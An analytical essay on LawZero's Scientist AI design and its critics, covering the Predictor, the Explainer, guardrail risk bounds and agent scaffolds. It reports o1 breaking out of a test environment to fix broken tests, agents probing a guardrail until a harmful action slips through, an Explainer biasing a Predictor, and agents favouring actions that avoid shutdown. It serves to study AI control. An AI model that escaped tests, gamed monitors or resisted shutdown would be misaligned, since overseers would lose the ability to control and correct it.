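The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, one of which is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed, so its owner has a growing reason to remove the human. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as a misplaced click, were deciding more and more games.

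The other reason is that choosing actions improves inference. A medical trial that adapts to results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Neural networks also do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, which examples to learn from and how long to compute. Gwern adds that an agent can always decide to only answer questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

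This last argument compares the best possible performance of each kind of system and leaves out safety. Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices that stay inside the computer. Picking its own training examples doesn't let a network gain anything by changing the world, so LawZero could accept much of this argument and still keep the Predictor free of world targets. The medical trial is a harder case because its useful choices affect patients.

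Other writers expect tools to become agents even if their developers start with good intentions. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan should consider all the resources its controller has. The AI itself may be the most effective of these, so the best plan could be to run it as an agent. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems by reinforcement learning, so the incident is poor evidence about a network trained toward a posterior. The incident is more relevant to the Explainer if developers train the Explainer to solve hard problems by any method that works.

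### What the Explainer gets rewarded for

LawZero agrees that a capable system has to direct its thinking, but it wants to measure success by accuracy. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation that does not determine what is true. During training, the Explainer generates statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor learns by assigning them probabilities.

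Likewise, the system may use a search or simulation tool only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question. The Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on, and if the result is a document, it must be contextualized first. Any component that picks searches must also be trained to improve the fit to the posterior, so LawZero in effect wants these components to pursue the epistemic versions of the value of information and the value of computation.

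If the Predictor were exact, the Explainer couldn't bias the Predictor's answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical will poison a river, and the Explainer raises the possibility that sunlight breaks the chemical down. The Predictor gives this a 50% chance. It puts the risk of poisoning at 2% if sunlight does break the chemical down and 18% if it doesn't, so the average is still 10%. By the rules of probability, the average would be 10% whatever statement the Explainer raised.

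A real Predictor makes mistakes. If it wrongly gave the sunlight statement a 90% chance, the average would fall to 3.6%. An Explainer that tried thousands of statements and kept those that made the chemical look safest would tend to find such mistakes. This is a problem for Fornasiere and colleagues' view that the Explainer can be untrustworthy as long as the Predictor is neutral. In the theory of proofs, a good verifier rarely accepts a false proof, however clever the prover is. Nobody has shown that a neural network has this property, and even a neutral Predictor can be wrong about particular statements. Safety therefore also depends on what the Explainer learns to look for.

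### Resting in uncertainty

LawZero is stricter about experiments. The system is meant to have no drive to settle open questions by experiment, and Fornasiere and colleagues add that a user would have no way to give it one.

Users could still get advice about experiments. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. A user asks the Predictor how likely each of two possible experiments is to give a positive result under each theory.

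| | Chance of a positive result if A is true | Chance if B is true | Expected squared error about A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No experiment** | – | – | 0.25 |
| **Experiment 1** | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |
| **Experiment 2** | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |

With four answers and a little arithmetic, people can see that Experiment 2 is far more informative. The Predictor doesn't need to want the result, and people can refuse to run the experiment if it is dangerous. But each round takes as long as people need to approve and perform the experiment. A rival that runs its own experiments could complete many rounds in that time.

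A system can learn something about causes without acting. LawZero's data would include records of experiments that people have already done, and the order of events also gives clues. Some critics argue that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts, because two things can occur together for many reasons. That overstates the problem, but the objection is stronger for new subjects, where no one has done the experiment that would separate the possible causes.

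### The guardrail as a chooser

The guardrail blocks answers that would add too much risk of harm, so it selects outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues call this "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and see no conflict with their claim about the Predictor, because the blocking rule is in the scaffold.

People must decide which harms to list, how much added risk to accept and what happens after a refusal. The guardrail measures added risk relative to withholding the answer, so silence counts as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases in which silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. For an AI agent controlling a power station, for example, designers would have to specify a safe action for when the guardrail blocks the agent's proposal.

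Defining harm is especially difficult. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis and isn't used to train the Predictor. This is an advantage because the Predictor won't learn to exploit flaws in the definition, but an agent under the guardrail's supervision can still exploit them.

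Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent proposes 1,000 different harmful actions and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A scaffold that makes the agent keep trying until the guardrail approves something therefore searches for the guardrail's mistakes, although every line of its code may look sensible. Auditors would need to check how often the system allows another attempt.

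Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that a neural network can do the guardrail's job. Many harms depend on how people react, so the guardrail has to predict the social world as well as the physical one. Worden also argues that without a manageable theory of how a device works, we can trust it only in the cases we have tested. For example, if a program multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 answers are right. Worden thinks neural networks have a similar problem and wants engineers to build world models with conventional software or symbolic AI.

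The comparison is too pessimistic about neural networks, which often answer new questions correctly, but it shows a limit to auditing. An auditor can read the rule that blocks an answer when the risk is too high, but the risk estimate comes from a network that the auditor can't read in the same way.

### Bounds on the risk of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a guarantee that holds even if the guardrail's average estimate is wrong. The posterior assigns probabilities to different theories of the world, one of which is assumed to be correct, though we don't know which. If the correct theory has a low probability, the average could badly understate a danger. It would be safer to act on the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

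Suppose an agent proposes an action and four theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm under this theory | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| D | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 3.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues prove results for two more cautious rules, assuming that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero.

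One rule uses the chance of harm under the theory with the highest value in the last column. That theory is C, so the guardrail would use 20% and block the action. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the rule's estimate will never be lower than the true risk once there are enough observations. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

The other rule allows for a source that changes over time. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. With α at 5%, the rule keeps A, B and C, since C has 9/99 of its combined total, but drops D, which has only 1/100. The guardrail then uses the highest risk among the kept theories, which is again 20%. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability that this maximum will never be below the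 true risk is at least 1 − δ.

That condition is demanding. Suppose the true theory takes 20 bits to describe, so its prior is about one in a million. For 95% confidence, α must be below about 1 in 21 million, and the guardrail must account for some theories that almost all the evidence counts against. A realistic theory of the world would be much longer than 20 bits, and nobody knows its prior.

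Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent could pull up to 25 levers in each game while learning how much they tended to pay, but the machine exploded if a single payout was too high. The levers that paid best were therefore also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, the rule with a very small α prevented most explosions by forbidding almost everything, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

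The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory. It still allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with a risk of up to 10%, because a series of 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. A guardrail that predicts each action's risk perfectly can therefore still fail if its designers set the threshold badly.

These rules reintroduce directed search into the guardrail, which has to look for the most alarming plausible theory while the agent waits. When the search succeeds, it raises the estimate of harm, so it typically fails by missing a danger. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search as an open problem, along with excessive caution and agents that learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

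The 2024 results concern the gap between the posterior and the truth, while the July 2026 theorem concerns the gap between the Predictor and the posterior. The two don't yet combine into one guarantee, partly because the 2026 guardrail averages over theories, which would allow the action in the table. The more cautious rules would require the system to estimate the risk under individual theories, but a complete theory of the evidence would generally be too large to handle.

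### Moving the goal into the code

In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent. A program would query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use these probabilities to decide what to do. Bengio believes that a modified form of training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee that the Predictor has. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents for future work.

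How the code combines the two goals would affect how much risk the program accepts. Suppose one action achieves the user's goal 95% of the time and causes harm 10% of the time, while another achieves the goal 70% of the time and causes harm 0.1% of the time. If harm is independent of success, the chance of achieving the goal without harm is 85.5% for the first action and 69.9% for the second. A program that picked the action with the higher chance would choose the first, which is 100 times as likely to cause harm, so it would also need a separate limit on the chance of harm.

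An agent of this kind could have the instrumental goals that worry Bengio. If avoiding shutdown makes success more likely, an accurate Predictor will assign a higher probability of success to actions that avoid it, and the program will rank those actions higher unless the safety goal or the guardrail rules them out. This holds whether the user's goal is in the code or in a network's weights, so moving the choice into the scaffold moves much of the danger there.

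Building an agent from a Predictor and a scaffold still removes some of the risk. People can read the goal and change it, and the estimates of harm come from a component that nobody trained to achieve the goal. In current agents, the same network may both pursue a task and judge whether its plan is safe. The advantage is largest when the scaffold is short and makes few decisions. It shrinks if the scaffold makes millions of calls to the Predictor, because an auditor who understands every line of the scaffold may still not foresee what the whole system will do.

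### Whether anyone would use it, and what happens if they do

LawZero answers the competitiveness objection by saying that the scaffold can supply whatever agency users need. Bengio had suggested that the Scientist AI might be more capable than leading companies' own systems, so Wiblin asked why those companies weren't investing heavily in it. Bengio replied that the mathematics wasn't public yet and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to current methods. This could explain their caution, but it isn't evidence that the system would perform well. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and critics think it may arrive too late to matter.

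Safety measures also directly reduce capability. A guardrail that blocks doubtful actions will block some good ones, and waiting for people to run experiments slows discovery. A company might accept these losses for a product that monitors its existing agents, since it would lose only the actions the monitor blocks. It would have less reason to accept them for its main system if a rival's system worked faster.

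Other critics worry about what would happen if the project succeeded. Someone who asked an excellent Predictor how to cure cancer might learn that the surest way is to build a powerful agent and give it the job. The answer could be honest and still lead people to build what LawZero wants to avoid. The guardrail is supposed to block answers like this, but it can do so only if its operators count building such an agent as a harm.

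Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power may now be a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because the Scientist AI offers a way to prevent the latter. He also acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. In LawZero's design, removing it might take only a small change to the scaffold, and the Predictor would keep giving accurate answers to whoever made that change.
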